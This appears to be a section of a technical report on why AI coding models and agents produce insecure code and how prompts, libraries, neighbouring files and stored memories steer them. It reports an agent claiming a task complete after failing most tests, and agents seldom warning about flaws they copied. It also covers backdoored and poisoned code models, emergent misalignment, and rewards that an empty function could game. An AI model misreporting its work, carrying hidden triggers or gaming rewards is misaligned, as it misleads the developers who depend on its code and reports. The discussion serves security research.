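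Veracode has its own explanation for why models do well on SQL injection (83% of tasks passed) and badly on log injection (12%). The argument has five steps:

1. A parameterised query is safer than a pasted one whatever value goes through it.
2. A model can therefore learn it as a surface pattern, without knowing where the value came from.
3. Cross-site scripting and log injection are different, because the model has to know whether a variable contains a user's text and where that text ends up.
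4. A model that is writing one function can't see this.
5. So models will keep failing on those flaws, and more training data won't help.

The first step is true of values but not of column names. Column names need an allow-list, which a model can't write without knowing which columns visitors may sort by. If Veracode is right, models should therefore do worse on column names than on values. The flaw in McKinsey's AI platform fits this prediction, since the program parameterised the values but pasted the field names into the SQL. There is no evidence of whether a model wrote that code. A fair test would give a model the same search function with and without a sort option and compare the results.

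YAML is a problem for the second step. `yaml.safe_load` depends on context almost as little as a placeholder does, since it is the better choice for nearly any file of plain settings. Yet 80% of the working Python answers to the YAML task in the test by Santos de Moura and colleagues were insecure. The prompt imported the unsafe loader, which clearly influenced the result, but a model that had firmly learned to always use `safe_load` would have ignored the import. Veracode's own Java results are also hard to reconcile with this step, because `PreparedStatement` is as safe in any context as a Python placeholder, yet models use it less reliably.

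The third and fourth steps look too pessimistic. The usual fix for log injection, removing line breaks from a message before logging it, is safe for almost any message, so a model could learn it as a surface pattern as well. Santos de Moura and colleagues also found that working answers from OpenAI's newest flagship model never contained cross-site scripting vulnerabilities, although the model was given only one function at a time. Their tasks, unlike some of Veracode's, make clear that the text comes from a user. So models may fail Veracode's tasks partly because the prompt leaves out necessary information, which a different prompt could supply.

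| Safe habit | Safe in nearly any context? | Do ordinary tests favour it? | How often models have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder for a value | yes | yes, if the data include an apostrophe | usually |
| Allow-list for a column name | no | no | no good figure |
| `yaml.safe_load` | yes | no, it rejects some files | 1 in 5 working Python answers to one task |
| Removing line breaks before logging | yes | no | almost never |

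The surface-pattern argument explains why placeholders are easy to learn, but a model still won't learn an easy pattern unless it is common in the training data or rewarded. Prominent advice has recommended placeholders for two decades, and functional tests sometimes favour them as well. Few programmers remove line breaks before logging, and ordinary tests pass if they don't. A model could probably learn to remove them if its developers trained for it, so step 5 doesn't follow.

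### How a newer model can lose a safe habit

Developers may train a new release on a different mix of code, change the later training or start again from scratch, and each of these can shift the probability that the model writes a given call. Even a small change in training might lower the probability of `safe_load` from 55% to 45%, and at a low temperature the model's usual answer would then flip from safe to unsafe.

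*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) repeated part of a 2021 test of Copilot and got more vulnerable suggestions in one of the SQL injection tasks than the original test had. The task was to save an order for shares, and Copilot pasted the user's input into the `INSERT` statement.

Santos de Moura and colleagues do not identify the cause of the regressions on unsafe deserialization. They mention other researchers' finding that further training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety behaviour, sometimes removing one safe habit while leaving another. They also found a clue in a different weakness. When asked to write a text search, earlier flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that looked for plain text. The newest ones treat the search term as a regular expression, a small pattern language in which an attacker can write a search that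 takes an enormous time to finish. The newer code is unsafe because it does more. Unsafe loaders also do more than safe ones, so a preference for general solutions could explain both regressions, but nobody has shown that training has given newer models this preference.

Specialising in code may also contribute, though it doesn't seem to make models less secure as a rule. Qwen's second release, a coding model, did much worse on unsafe deserialization, and the general-purpose release after it recovered. But Veracode's averages for coding and general models are only a point apart.

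Outsiders can't settle the question because developers rarely publish their training data or the intermediate versions of a model. A developer could run a test such as `loader_is_safe` after each stage of training to find out at least when the model stopped writing the unsafe call.

### Training on insecure code

Conversely, adding flawed code to the training data makes a model less safe. Improta and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Cotroneo and others, who fine-tuned models on small sets with different shares of vulnerable functions. As the share rose, the models wrote more vulnerable code, and the increase was steeper than proportional.

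An attacker could publish flawed code for a model developer to collect as training data, which researchers call data poisoning. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes work in which a handful of crafted files steered a code-completion model towards insecure suggestions, sometimes only for one chosen project. In another experiment, a model trained to insert flaws under a certain condition kept doing so after safety training. Aghakhani and colleagues (2023) chose unsafe deserialization as one of their targets in *TrojanPuzzle*. These research demonstrations don't show that poisoning causes the flaws in ordinary generated code, which careless public code is enough to explain.

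Training on insecure code can also change how a model behaves outside programming. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws, including SQL injection and careless file permissions. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but about 20% of its replies to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming were also harmful or hostile. Later experiments produced similar behaviour by training models on bad medical advice, so the effect isn't specific to code.

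Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on secure answers to similar tasks did not change in this way, and neither did a model fine-tuned on the same insecure answers when the user had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The change seems to have depended on whether the code looked like a betrayal of the user. An old tutorial that pastes user input into a query contains an honest mistake, and it appears among millions of ordinary files in the training data, so the result is weak evidence that such code would make a model hostile. It is a better reason for developers to check any small, specialised set of code before fine-tuning a model on it.

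## How the prompt, the library and the existing code steer the choice

A code model gets its general habits from training, but it can still write a safe call in one file and an unsafe one in the next. Much of the difference comes from the model's context, including the file's imports, the library it has to use, nearby functions and, with some assistants, notes saved from earlier conversations. A reviewer can often trace an unsafe call back to one of these.

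### An imported loader

The clearest case is the YAML task in CWEval. The model gets the start of a file, with a function signature, a comment describing the behaviour and the imports that the solution may use. A file of this kind might begin like this:

```python
import yaml
from yaml import Loader

def load_settings(text):
    """Return the settings in a YAML document."""
```

Santos de Moura and colleagues pooled the answers from all 32 of their models and measured the conditional vulnerability rate, the share of working answers that were insecure. It was 0.80 in Python and 0.00 in JavaScript, where the models used a YAML loader that is safe by default. They also read Python samples from the first and newest flagship in each family. Most passed the imported `Loader` to `yaml.load`, and all of those were insecure. About one in five called `yaml.safe_load` instead, and all of those were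 secure.

The import leaves the safe call available, but it puts an unsafe name in the text just before the model has to fill in an argument of the same name. After writing `yaml.load(text, Loader=`, the model is most likely to repeat the name it has just read. Upgrading PyYAML won't help. *Fully loaded* (Hardaway, 2022) found `yaml.Loader` unsafe in every release.

### Whether the prompt is a fair test

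The YAML prompt is a poor test of how often models load YAML unsafely without steering, because it imports the unsafe loader. Santos de Moura and colleagues used only prompts that don't ask for secure code, but the import still hints at the unsafe answer. A model could even take it as an instruction, since the imports are there for the solution to use. Many programmers who opened this file would also use the imported loader.

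The test is still realistic. PyYAML's own documentation passes `Loader=Loader` in its first example, so real projects contain files that start this way, and a coding agent that adds a function to one of them faces the same situation as the models in the test. The models were also able to give the safe answer, since they did so one time in five. So the 0.80 is a reasonable measure of how often models follow an unsafe suggestion in the file, but a bad estimate of how often they would choose the unsafe loader without one.

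The comparison between languages can't show how much of the 0.80 comes from the import, because the Python and JavaScript tasks also differ in their libraries and in the code that models learned from. An older result suggests the import matters. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot three YAML tasks in Python, which they describe without mentioning an imported loader. Most of the suggestions were safe, although the top suggestion for one task was not. This evidence is weak because the model and tasks were different. A direct test would run the same Python prompt with and without the import.

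### What the library makes easy

The YAML result fits a wider pattern in the same study. Models tend to write the shortest code that works, and whether that code is safe depends on the library. Signature checks are another example. Many websites give a visitor a signed token as proof of login, and the program must check the signature when the token comes back. A careful check also specifies which signing algorithm it accepts. Omitting that restriction is classified as CWE-347.

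| Task | Language | What the model had to work with | Insecure share of working answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load YAML | Python | an imported unsafe loader | 80% |
| Load YAML | JavaScript | a loader that is safe by default | 0% |
| Check a signed token | Python | a library that raises an error unless the caller names an algorithm | 4% |
| Check a signed token | C | no such requirement | 71% |
| Check a signed token | Go | no such requirement | 73% |

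Almost every Python answer to the token task names the algorithm, because code that omits it fails. The insecure C and Go answers verify the signature with the key but accept any algorithm from the same family.

Whether Python is the safer language depends on the task. When the task was to evaluate a formula that a user typed, Python answers usually parsed it with tools from the standard library. JavaScript has no expression parser in its standard library, so JavaScript answers mostly passed the formula to `eval` or `new Function`, which run it as code. When the task was to unpack an archive, the prompts for C and C++ contained an example with no check on where the files would go, and the answers copied it. Python answers called the ready-made `extractall` without a filter. Go had neither an example in the prompt nor a ready-made function, and most Go answers included their own check.

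The lack of a shortcut therefore helped in the archive task and hurt in the formula task, so I don't expect a simple rule such as "high-level languages are safer" to hold. It is more useful for a reviewer to ask what the shortest working call in the file's particular library does with hostile input. In PyYAML with that import, the call runs code, while in js-yaml since version 4 it returns plain data.

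Database libraries differ from YAML libraries here because nearly all of them accept a finished query string as readily as a query with placeholders. Swapping one database library for another should therefore change little, and it made little difference in the 2021 experiment below.

### One SQL prompt in seventeen versions

Copilot's task was to complete a function that removes an email address from all subscriptions in a database. Pearce and colleagues wrote one prompt and sixteen variations, each with a single change, and collected up to 25 usable suggestions for each. These are some of the results:

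| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable suggestions |
|---|---|
| none | 6 of 25 |
| a safe database function above the task | 0 of 18 |
| an unsafe database function above the task | 17 of 18 |
| "in a secure manner" at the start of the comment | 10 of 25 |
| a comment that an SQL injection had been fixed | 12 of 25 |
| a famous Python programmer as the file's author | 4 of 25 |
| the study's lead author as the file's author | 11 of 24 |
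| spelling mistakes throughout the file | 13 of 23 |
| the `sqlite3` library in place of `MySQLdb` | 9 of 25 |
| the `postgres` library in place of `MySQLdb` | 6 of 24 |

The experiment by Pearce and colleagues gives no good evidence that author names, spelling or a request for security made any difference. They suggested that the famous programmer's name might be associated with better code, but rightly warned that the samples may be too small for statistical conclusions. Without the two prompts that had an extra database function, 135 of the remaining 371 suggestions were vulnerable, or 36%. If the other fifteen prompts all had the same true rate of 36%, chance alone would produce a spread about as wide as the one they got.

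The effect of the extra database function, however, is unlikely to be chance. If the true rate of unsafe suggestions were 36%, 18 safe suggestions in a row would happen about once in 3,000 tries, and 17 unsafe ones out of 18 would be rarer still. The added function did a separate job, so Copilot had no need to call or copy it, but the way it built its query was enough to determine how Copilot built the next one.

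Pearce and colleagues suggested that the security of a project's existing SQL is the strongest predictor of whether its new SQL will be vulnerable. The experiment supports this for one prompt and one early model.

Snyk, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, reported the same outcome in a demonstration titled *copilot amplifies insecure codebases by replicating vulnerabilities*. Copilot first wrote a product search with named parameters. When the demonstrators opened a file with an unsafe query in a neighbouring tab and repeated the request, Copilot inserted the input directly into the query. This is a single before-and-after pair, and Copilot's output is partly random, so the demonstration illustrates the effect but does not measure it.

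### Agents that work next to other applications

A completion tool sees the text around the cursor and perhaps a few open files, while a coding agent can search the whole project. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents reproduce flaws from the code they read.

Agents had to write a complete web backend from a specification. There were 96 tasks, covering 24 applications, each built once in Python, Go, JavaScript and Rust. The tests covered seven types of flaw, including SQL injection but not unsafe deserialization. SQL injection applied to 19 of the 24 applications.

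Each agent did every task three times under each of three conditions. The project was empty in one condition, and in the other two it already held up to five finished applications that shared at least one possible flaw type with the new one. Sun and colleagues had prepared working secure and insecure versions of each finished application. The new application didn't depend on the old ones, and the prompt didn't mention them. The score was the share of runs that passed every functional test and resisted every attack.

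This is how the score changed, in percentage points, compared with the empty project. The −3.5 and the +2.8 follow from the other published figures:

| Model | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | +2.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

These effects are small compared with Copilot's change from 0 of 18 to 17 of 18, and some of them could be noise. Each score for one model comes from 288 runs, and the difference between two such scores can have a standard error of about four points. I would not be convinced by the −3.4-point difference alone. The 7.8-point difference is better supported because it is in the same direction for all three models and grew when Sun and colleagues raised the number of neighbours from one to five.

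They also tried adding a sentence to the prompt:

- One version told the agent to explore the existing services and follow their structure and code style. This strengthened the neighbours' influence in both directions. GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighbours doubled, from 4.5 points to 9.0.
- Another said, "Be careful when using existing code, and don't bring in bugs from it." Claude Opus 5 returned to its score in the empty project, GLM 5.3 recovered partly and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than with no instruction. The agents also gained less from secure neighbours than when told to follow the style, so the warning seems to make them rely less on existing code of any quality.
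- A general reminder to follow security best practices raised scores a lot in the empty project. Added to the instruction to follow the style, it reduced the harm from insecure neighbours but did not remove it for any of the three models.

Prompts often include an instruction like "follow the existing style," and many teams put something similar in their standing instructions. This is harmless in a project that uses parameterized queries, but in one that pastes values into SQL strings, it amounts to a request for more queries built that way.

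The scores barely changed when the insecure neighbours had flaws that couldn't occur in the new application, so insecure code did not make the agents less careful overall. Sun and colleagues also introduced one type of flaw at a time into the neighbours and counted how often the same type appeared in the new code. The largest increases were for poorly protected credentials (CWE-522), file paths that lead outside the intended folder (CWE-22) and cross-site scripting (CWE-79).

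SQL injection is missing from that list, even though it applied to more of the applications than any other flaw. The most likely reason is that agents now use placeholders so habitually that a few bad examples seldom change this. That would fit the Tenzai test, where none of the 15 applications had an exploitable SQL injection. If so, Copilot's 17 out of 18 dates from when the habit was weaker, and a reviewer of a current agent's work should worry more about copied loaders and access checks than about copied queries. The part about loaders is a guess, since nobody tested them here.

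### When the new code has to resemble the old

The effect was much larger in a second experiment by Sun and colleagues, on real C and C++ projects such as FFmpeg, which handles video files. They took 20 places where a project had once contained a memory-safety flaw, which let the program read or write outside the memory it had set aside. They removed the code at each place and asked an agent to fill the gap from a short description. Each project had code elsewhere that did a similar job. Most of that code included the necessary check in one copy of the project and lacked it in the other.

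Across five models and five runs per task, the share of secure results averaged 35.4 percentage points lower in the copies with insecure code. The drop ranged from 25 to 49 points and was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which fell from 91% to 42%.

One of the tasks came from OpenSC, a program for smart cards. The agent had to add two bytes to the end of a file path held in a fixed amount of memory. In both copies, GPT-5.6 Sol searched the project, found a function that did the same for another type of card and said that it would reuse its logic. In the secure copy, that function began by checking that there was room for two more bytes:

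```c
if (p->len >= SC_MAX_PATH_SIZE - 2)
```

The agent copied the check along with the rest of the existing code, and the attack failed. The other copy of that code lacked the check, so the agent's code lacked it too, and the same attack crashed the program.

Telling the agents to follow the project's style widened the difference in scores between the secure and insecure copies to 39–55 points, while the warning about existing bugs and the security reminder narrowed it to 11–32. Even with the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% in the secure copies and 68% in the insecure ones.

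Sun and colleagues suggest that the effect is larger here because the agents needed the surrounding code to do the task, whereas the web applications stood alone. The choice of tasks must also contribute. They kept only places where the project had similar code to imitate, so the figure of 35 points applies when a near copy is available and would be too high for coding tasks in general. But a project's second database query or settings loader is often a near copy of the first.

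An earlier experiment in *SoK* (2025), a survey of security in AI coding tools, found no such effect. It showed models either a vulnerable function or its repaired version before they wrote code. The version shown made a difference of only 1.0 to 5.5% across six models, which chance could easily explain. Asking a model to imitate the example's pattern didn't change the result. The two studies may disagree partly because they identified vulnerabilities differently. Sun and colleagues ran attacks against the finished programs, while the earlier experiment seems to have relied on a language model to spot flaws, and errors in its judgments can hide a real difference. The earlier experiment also used one isolated function as the example, while the agents in the later study could look for the code closest to their task.

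### What agents say about the flaws they copied

Sun and colleagues then went back to the vulnerable C and C++ code that three of the agents had written next to insecure examples. They continued each conversation in two separate branches. In one, they wrote, "Review the implementation you just wrote. Does it contain any bugs?" In the other, they asked the agent why it had implemented the code that way.

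| Model | Review named the actual flaw | Explanation cited similar vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| Average | 69.9% | 76.5% |

A review counted as correct only if it identified the specific flaw. In about seven cases out of ten, the agent found the mistake it had made minutes earlier, so ignorance can't be the main reason for those mistakes. Writing and reviewing are different tasks, and an agent filling a gap to match a description has no step that requires it to check whether the code it is copying is any good.

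The 69.9% may still overstate how well the agents detect the flaw. The question suggests that there may be a bug, and a reviewer who lists every conceivable problem will often include the real one. Sun and colleagues don't say how often the agents reported the same flaw in code that didn't have it, so it is hard to know how much to trust such a review. The agents did much worse when they weren't asked. In their final messages, three of the five models never warned about the flaw, while Claude Opus 5 warned about it for 5.9% of its vulnerable implementations and Claude Opus 5.5 for 11.8%. A final message that mentions no problems is therefore very weak evidence that the code is safe.

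The explanations need more caution than the reviews. A model writes its explanation afterwards, from a conversation that contains the existing code, so "I followed the existing code" is plausible whether or not it is the true cause. The model has no record of why it preferred one line over another and can only give a likely account. An agent may also imitate a file without mentioning it.

This study provides better evidence for checking the explanations because the researchers changed the existing code and measured the effect. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 58% of runs with insecure examples and 9% with secure ones, a reduction of 84%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because GPT-5.6 Sol isn't one of the three agents in the table and secure examples themselves help prevent failures, but they are close enough to suggest that the explanations were mostly right. An agent's explanation for a single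 unsafe call that nobody has tested this way is best treated as a possible cause to check.

### Preferences stored in an assistant's memory

Some assistants save notes about a user and use them in later conversations. A developer who once asked for an unsafe shortcut while debugging may get it again weeks later, even if nothing in the current prompt calls for it.

In *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking an assistant to remember an insecure coding preference makes its later code more vulnerable. They used ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok on 194 security-related tasks in five languages. For each task they told the assistant something like "Please remember that I prefer using pickle.loads() for ease of debugging", started a new session and asked for the code three times. Average vulnerability rates rose in every combination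 of assistant and language, by between 2.7 and 50.3 points. On the Python tasks the increase was 13.8 points for ChatGPT, 11.3 for Gemini, 4.7 for Grok and 2.7 for Qwen.

They also gave ChatGPT and Gemini the same preference in the prompt itself, where the user could see it:

| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable answers, no preference | 53.0% | 55.0% |
| Vulnerable answers, preference in memory | 64.0% | 70.3% |
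| Vulnerable answers, preference in the prompt | 61.3% | 62.0% |
| Vulnerable answers with a warning, preference in memory | 27.6% | 15.2% |
| Vulnerable answers with a warning, preference in the prompt | 67.4% | 57.5% |
| Answers that mention the preference, when in memory | 2.3% | 10.3% |
| Answers that mention the preference, when in the prompt | 56.3% | 57.3% |

A preference stored in memory increased vulnerabilities at least as much as one in the prompt, but the assistants rarely mentioned it and warned about the resulting code far less often than when the preference was in the prompt. In one case, the prompt asked for a configuration to be loaded with `pickle`. Gemini wrote the unsafe call with or without the stored preference, but explained the danger only without it. Overall, though, warnings were slightly more common with memory than without it, rising from 22.0% to 27.6% for ChatGPT.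 This increase was smaller than the increase in vulnerabilities.

When the researchers stated a new preference for a different function, both assistants saved it alongside the old one. When they stated the opposite of the old preference, ChatGPT replaced the old entry every time. Gemini kept both, but its code became about as safe as it had been with no memory. Rewording the coding request made little difference, so a stored preference can affect any later task where the same function would fit.

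The experiment was close to a worst case. Each stored preference matched the flaw the next task was designed to provoke, which would seldom happen by accident. The models were also old by current standards, since ChatGPT ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran 2.5 Flash. It is also debatable whether an assistant is wrong to follow a preference its user stated. SQL injection again looked harder to induce than other flaws. Grok wrote no injectable SQL with or without the stored preferences, and the other three assistants wrote some in both conditions.

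### Rerunning the request with one thing changed

None of these studies can tell a reviewer why a particular model wrote a particular unsafe call. A small experiment usually can:

1. Save what the model saw. For a chat, that is the prompt, the conversation so far and any stored memories. For an agent, it is also the standing instructions and the log of files it opened and commands it ran. The log can be surprising: in half of its C and C++ runs, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to fetch the project's original source code, and failed only because Sun and colleagues had switched off the network.
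2. List the suspects, such as an import, an example in the prompt, a similar function in another file, an instruction to follow the style, a saved preference or the library itself.
3. Make one new version of the request for each suspect, changing nothing else. Add a version with a harmless change, such as a renamed variable, to see how much the rate moves for no reason.
4. Run every version many times in fresh sessions, with the same model and settings, and with memory off unless memory is the suspect.
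5. Run a security test such as `loader_is_safe` on the answers that work, and compare the rates.

Here are invented results for the YAML file at the start of this section, with 50 working answers for each version:

| Version | Unsafe answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| original, with `from yaml import Loader` | 40 of 50 | 80% |
| harmless change: the function has another name | 38 of 50 | 76% |
| the `Loader` import deleted, `import yaml` kept | 14 of 50 | 28% |
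| `from yaml import SafeLoader` in its place | 1 of 50 | 2% |

Deleting the import lowers the rate by 52 points. The standard error of a difference between two rates is

```
sqrt( p1 (1 - p1) / n1  +  p2 (1 - p2) / n2 )
```

which is 8.5 points here, so the true effect is probably between 35 and 69 points. The import explains most of the unsafe answers. The remaining 28% is what this model does with PyYAML when the file gives it no hint, and a reviewer who only deleted the import would still have that to deal with. The four-point change from the new function name is well within the noise.

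The number of answers needed depends on how large a difference the reviewer hopes to find. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold, each version needs roughly this many working answers:

| Unsafe rate before and after the change | Working answers per version |
|---|---|
| 80% and 30% | 15 |
| 60% and 25% | 30 |
| 10% and 2% | 140 |
| 40% and 30% | 360 |

An imported loader or a nearly identical function in the same project can have an effect large enough to show up in 30 answers. Detecting a smaller effect, like that of the neighbouring web applications, takes hundreds of answers, which is rarely worth the time for one finding when an agent takes minutes per run. A faster first test is to paste the suspect file into an ordinary prompt, without the agent, and ask for the same function. If adding the file sharply changes the rate of vulnerable answers, it is a likely cause,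 though the agent may have read other files too.

Sometimes changing the prompt, the files or the memory does not change the rate of unsafe code. In that case, either the model tends to write unsafe code or the library makes the unsafe call easier than the safe one. Asking the same model for the same function with a different library, or in a language whose usual loader is safe by default, will often show which is the cause.

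## How to get a model to write the safe call

A team that knows why a model wrote an unsafe call can change the prompt, the project, the model or the way its software picks tokens. The prompt is the easiest place to start.

### Asking in the prompt

Peng and colleagues added one sentence to every CWEval prompt: "Your code should be secure and should NOT contain any vulnerability." These are the results for one attempt per task, before and after:

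| Model | Answers that work | Answers that work and are secure | Working answers that are insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75% → 75% | 45% → 48% | 41% → 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 74% → 72% | 43% → 47% | 41% → 34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71% → 68% | 35% → 36% | 50% → 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72% → 66% | 40% → 37% | 45% → 44% |

The reminder helped three models a little and made Llama less useful. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) tested the idea again on the same tasks with six newer models. A plain security instruction again narrowed the gap, with little loss of working code.

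A general reminder can fail because the model still has to identify the relevant flaw. In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) asked the open model QwQ 32B for a function that greets a user by name on a web page. When told to write secure code, the model considered security but only stripped spaces from the name. It still put the name into the page unescaped, which allowed cross-site scripting. Reminders can also hurt performance on tasks where security is irrelevant. On general programming problems, security instructions lowered the scores of OpenAI's o4-mini by 4.1 points and o3 by 6.2.

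Longer prompts do better. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues tried three on ten tasks in four languages, with one task for each weakness. Their score adds up the severity of every flaw that the scanner found, and the percentages here are averages over five models:

| Prompt | Fall in total severity | Unsafe deserialization |
|---|---|---|
| Shows insecure code and forbids anything like it | 20% | only 8% less with GPT-4.1 |
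| Lists general rules, such as "Prevent insecure deserialization" | 44% | gone in every model except GPT-5 |
| Has the model write its own secure-coding prompt first | 60% | gone |

Insecure examples probably work badly because they show the model the unsafe pattern, much as an unsafe function in a neighbouring file does. The list of rules had side effects. Models told to clean all input sometimes wrote regular expressions that an attacker could make extremely slow. GPT-5's Python answers passed 83% of the functional tests with the list and 96% without it, although GPT-4.1's Java answers did slightly better with it.

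The researchers also tried naming the safe function, for example telling the model to pass file names through `secure_filename`. Total severity fell by 70% to 73% in Python, but in Java the result ranged from a 37% fall to a 12% rise. The score counted every weakness in an answer, and an instruction about file names won't remove a hard-coded password from the same function. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well an instruction such as "use `yaml.safe_load`" prevents the one flaw it targets. A team can measure this by running the `loader_is_safe` test on fifty answers with the instruction and fifty without.

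### Rules and helpers in the project

Many teams avoid retyping such instructions by putting them in a file that a coding agent loads at the start of every session, usually `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. It isn't clear how much such a file changes the code. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) tested files that presented defensive checks as bad engineering, using three agent set-ups on 36 C and C++ tasks. The share of secure answers changed by between −8 and +6 points, which is within the noise. Each agent did each task only once per version, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested a helpful file. Three of four agents' scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points, while the fourth agent failed most of the tests and still reported the task complete.

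A rules file is worth writing, but a team shouldn't treat it as a security control. Anthropic describes `CLAUDE.md` as context, not enforced configuration. Anyone who can edit the file can influence the agent, so the team should review changes to it as it reviews changes to code.

A stronger measure is to put an approved function in the project and have the rules point to it. Here is one for queries:

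```python
from typing import LiteralString

def fetch_all(cur, query: LiteralString, params=()):
    return cur.execute(query, params).fetchall()
```

Python 3.11 added `LiteralString`, a type for text built only from strings in the source code. If a database function's query parameter has this type, a type checker such as Pyright accepts a fixed query with placeholders and rejects an f-string that contains a visitor's `name`. Python ignores the annotation at run time, so this works only if the agent's code must pass the type checker before the agent finishes.

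The evidence for helpers is indirect. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, secure neighbouring code raised agents' scores, and models tend to write the shortest call that works. A helper makes the safe call short and gives models a safe pattern to copy. If a project keeps its old unsafe functions next to the new helper, models could copy either, and in the same experiments a security reminder did not fully cancel the effect of insecure neighbouring code.

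### Looking up advice before writing

To write a specific instruction, someone has to know which flaw to expect. Retrieval systems are meant to remove that requirement by searching a collection of security advice for entries that fit the task and adding them to the prompt.

Gadey, Tohn and colleagues (2026), in *SEEK*, organise the collection by CWE number. It holds 964 real vulnerabilities with their repairs, attached to a map of 969 CWE entries. For a function that loads settings from YAML, the system would work roughly like this:

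1. A language model reads the request and predicts the likely weaknesses, here CWE-502, with a guess at the cause and a few lines of the unsafe code it expects.
2. The program goes to CWE-502 on the map and collects the vulnerabilities attached to that entry and to any narrower entries directly below it.
3. It ranks them by similarity to the predicted cause and code, and keeps at most four.
4. A language model throws out irrelevant ones. If the prediction itself looks wrong, it sends the task back to step 1 once.
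5. The program adds the repairs to the prompt as general advice, plus the repaired code if it is in the right language.

Gadey and colleagues tested five open models on CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 94 tasks in C and Python that uses unit tests to check whether code works and CodeQL to check whether it is secure. The share of answers that both worked and were secure rose in every model, by 4.5 to 12.8 percentage points. Google's Gemma 4 31B gained the most, rising from 65% to 77%. The share of answers that worked, whether or not they were secure, fell by 0.2 to 6 points.

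The map of CWE entries matters less than the advice. When the researchers searched the whole collection without the map, Gemma 4 still reached 73%, keeping about two thirds of the gain. The extra steps also take time. A sample task took 22 to 32 seconds, including 8 to 14 seconds to write the code.

Retrieval can return advice that doesn't fit the task, and the model may then write worse code. CodeGuarder, an earlier system, looks for code that does a similar job. In tests on CWEval with six models, it led them to write less working code, which cancelled much of its security gain. BRACE, which has a model analyse the task's risks before writing code, did best on average and kept nearly all the working code.

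A team probably does not need retrieval for SQL injection and unsafe loading. The advice is only a line or two long, so a team that knows about these flaws can put it in every relevant prompt. Retrieval makes more sense for the hundreds of weaknesses that nobody on the team has thought about.

### Training the model

Fine-tuning can train a model to write secure code without the user asking for it. SafeCoder trains on pairs of secure and insecure versions of the same code, raising the probability of the secure tokens and lowering that of the insecure ones. On CWEval, as described earlier, this halved the share of answers that worked, and more attempts didn't close the gap. With 50 tries per task, the original CodeLlama produced a working answer 82% of the time and the trained version 42%.

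Small training sets can also make a model look better than it is. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 54 secure examples per language, and both SQL injection and unsafe deserialization disappeared from their answers. But the examples were solutions to the same ten tasks used for testing. The improvement mostly carried over to new tasks covering three of the weaknesses, including SQL injection. Unsafe deserialization was not retested, so it is unclear whether the models learned to load files safely or just learned the answer to one exercise.

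Wang and colleagues train on reasoning instead. They took 1,327 ordinary programming problems in which a security mistake was possible and told a stronger model to solve them by listing the relevant CWE entries, drafting the code and then revising it. They then trained smaller models to produce the same reasoning without the instructions. After this training, 62% of QwQ 32B's answers on CWEval worked and were secure, up from 48%. The whole process cost under $100. On whole web applications the gain was smaller, from 18% to 22%. Scores on general programming problems changed by between −6.8 and +2 points, depending on the model.

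Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, and the difficulty is in defining good. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses this formula, where the security score comes from the scanner Bandit:

```
reward = 0.6 × (share of tests passed) + 0.4 × (security score)
```

With weights of 0.6 for passing tests and 0.4 for security, an empty function earns 0.4, because it passes no tests and contains no flaws. Suppose a model's real attempts all score zero on security, and a proportion *p* pass every test while the rest pass none. Their average reward is 0.6*p*, which is less than 0.4 when *p* is below two thirds, so on hard tests the model would earn more by writing nothing. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) addresses this by penalising answers whose length differs greatly from the original's. A simpler fix would be to multiply the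 two scores, so that code passing no tests earns nothing.

The scanner can also give every answer the same score. In the pilot for *SecureCodeRL*, Bandit found nothing wrong with any answer, so the security term of the reward was always 1 and could not have helped train the model. For SQL injection and unsafe deserialization, tests such as `search_is_safe` and `loader_is_safe` would be better rewards because they check what the code does.

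*SecCodePRM* (2026) uses a reward model during generation to choose between partly written answers. On CWEval, working answers rose by about 11%, and answers that were both working and secure rose by 13%.

### Blocking unsafe tokens

Constrained decoding leaves the model unchanged but restricts which tokens the software can pick, so that the output must contain certain text or can't contain other text. CodeGuard+ is both a benchmark and a method of this kind. Constrained decoding needs access to the token probabilities, which rules out most commercial models, and somebody has to write the constraints. A ban on `yaml.UnsafeLoader` is easy to write but misses `yaml.Loader`, which does the same thing. A ban on f-strings inside `execute` misses a query built two lines earlier and blocks a harmless f-string that inserts a column from an allow-list. A model can also satisfy the constraints without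 doing the task. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) shows a case where constrained decoding replaced a working but unsafe function with an import and an empty function declaration.

### Security gained by losing function

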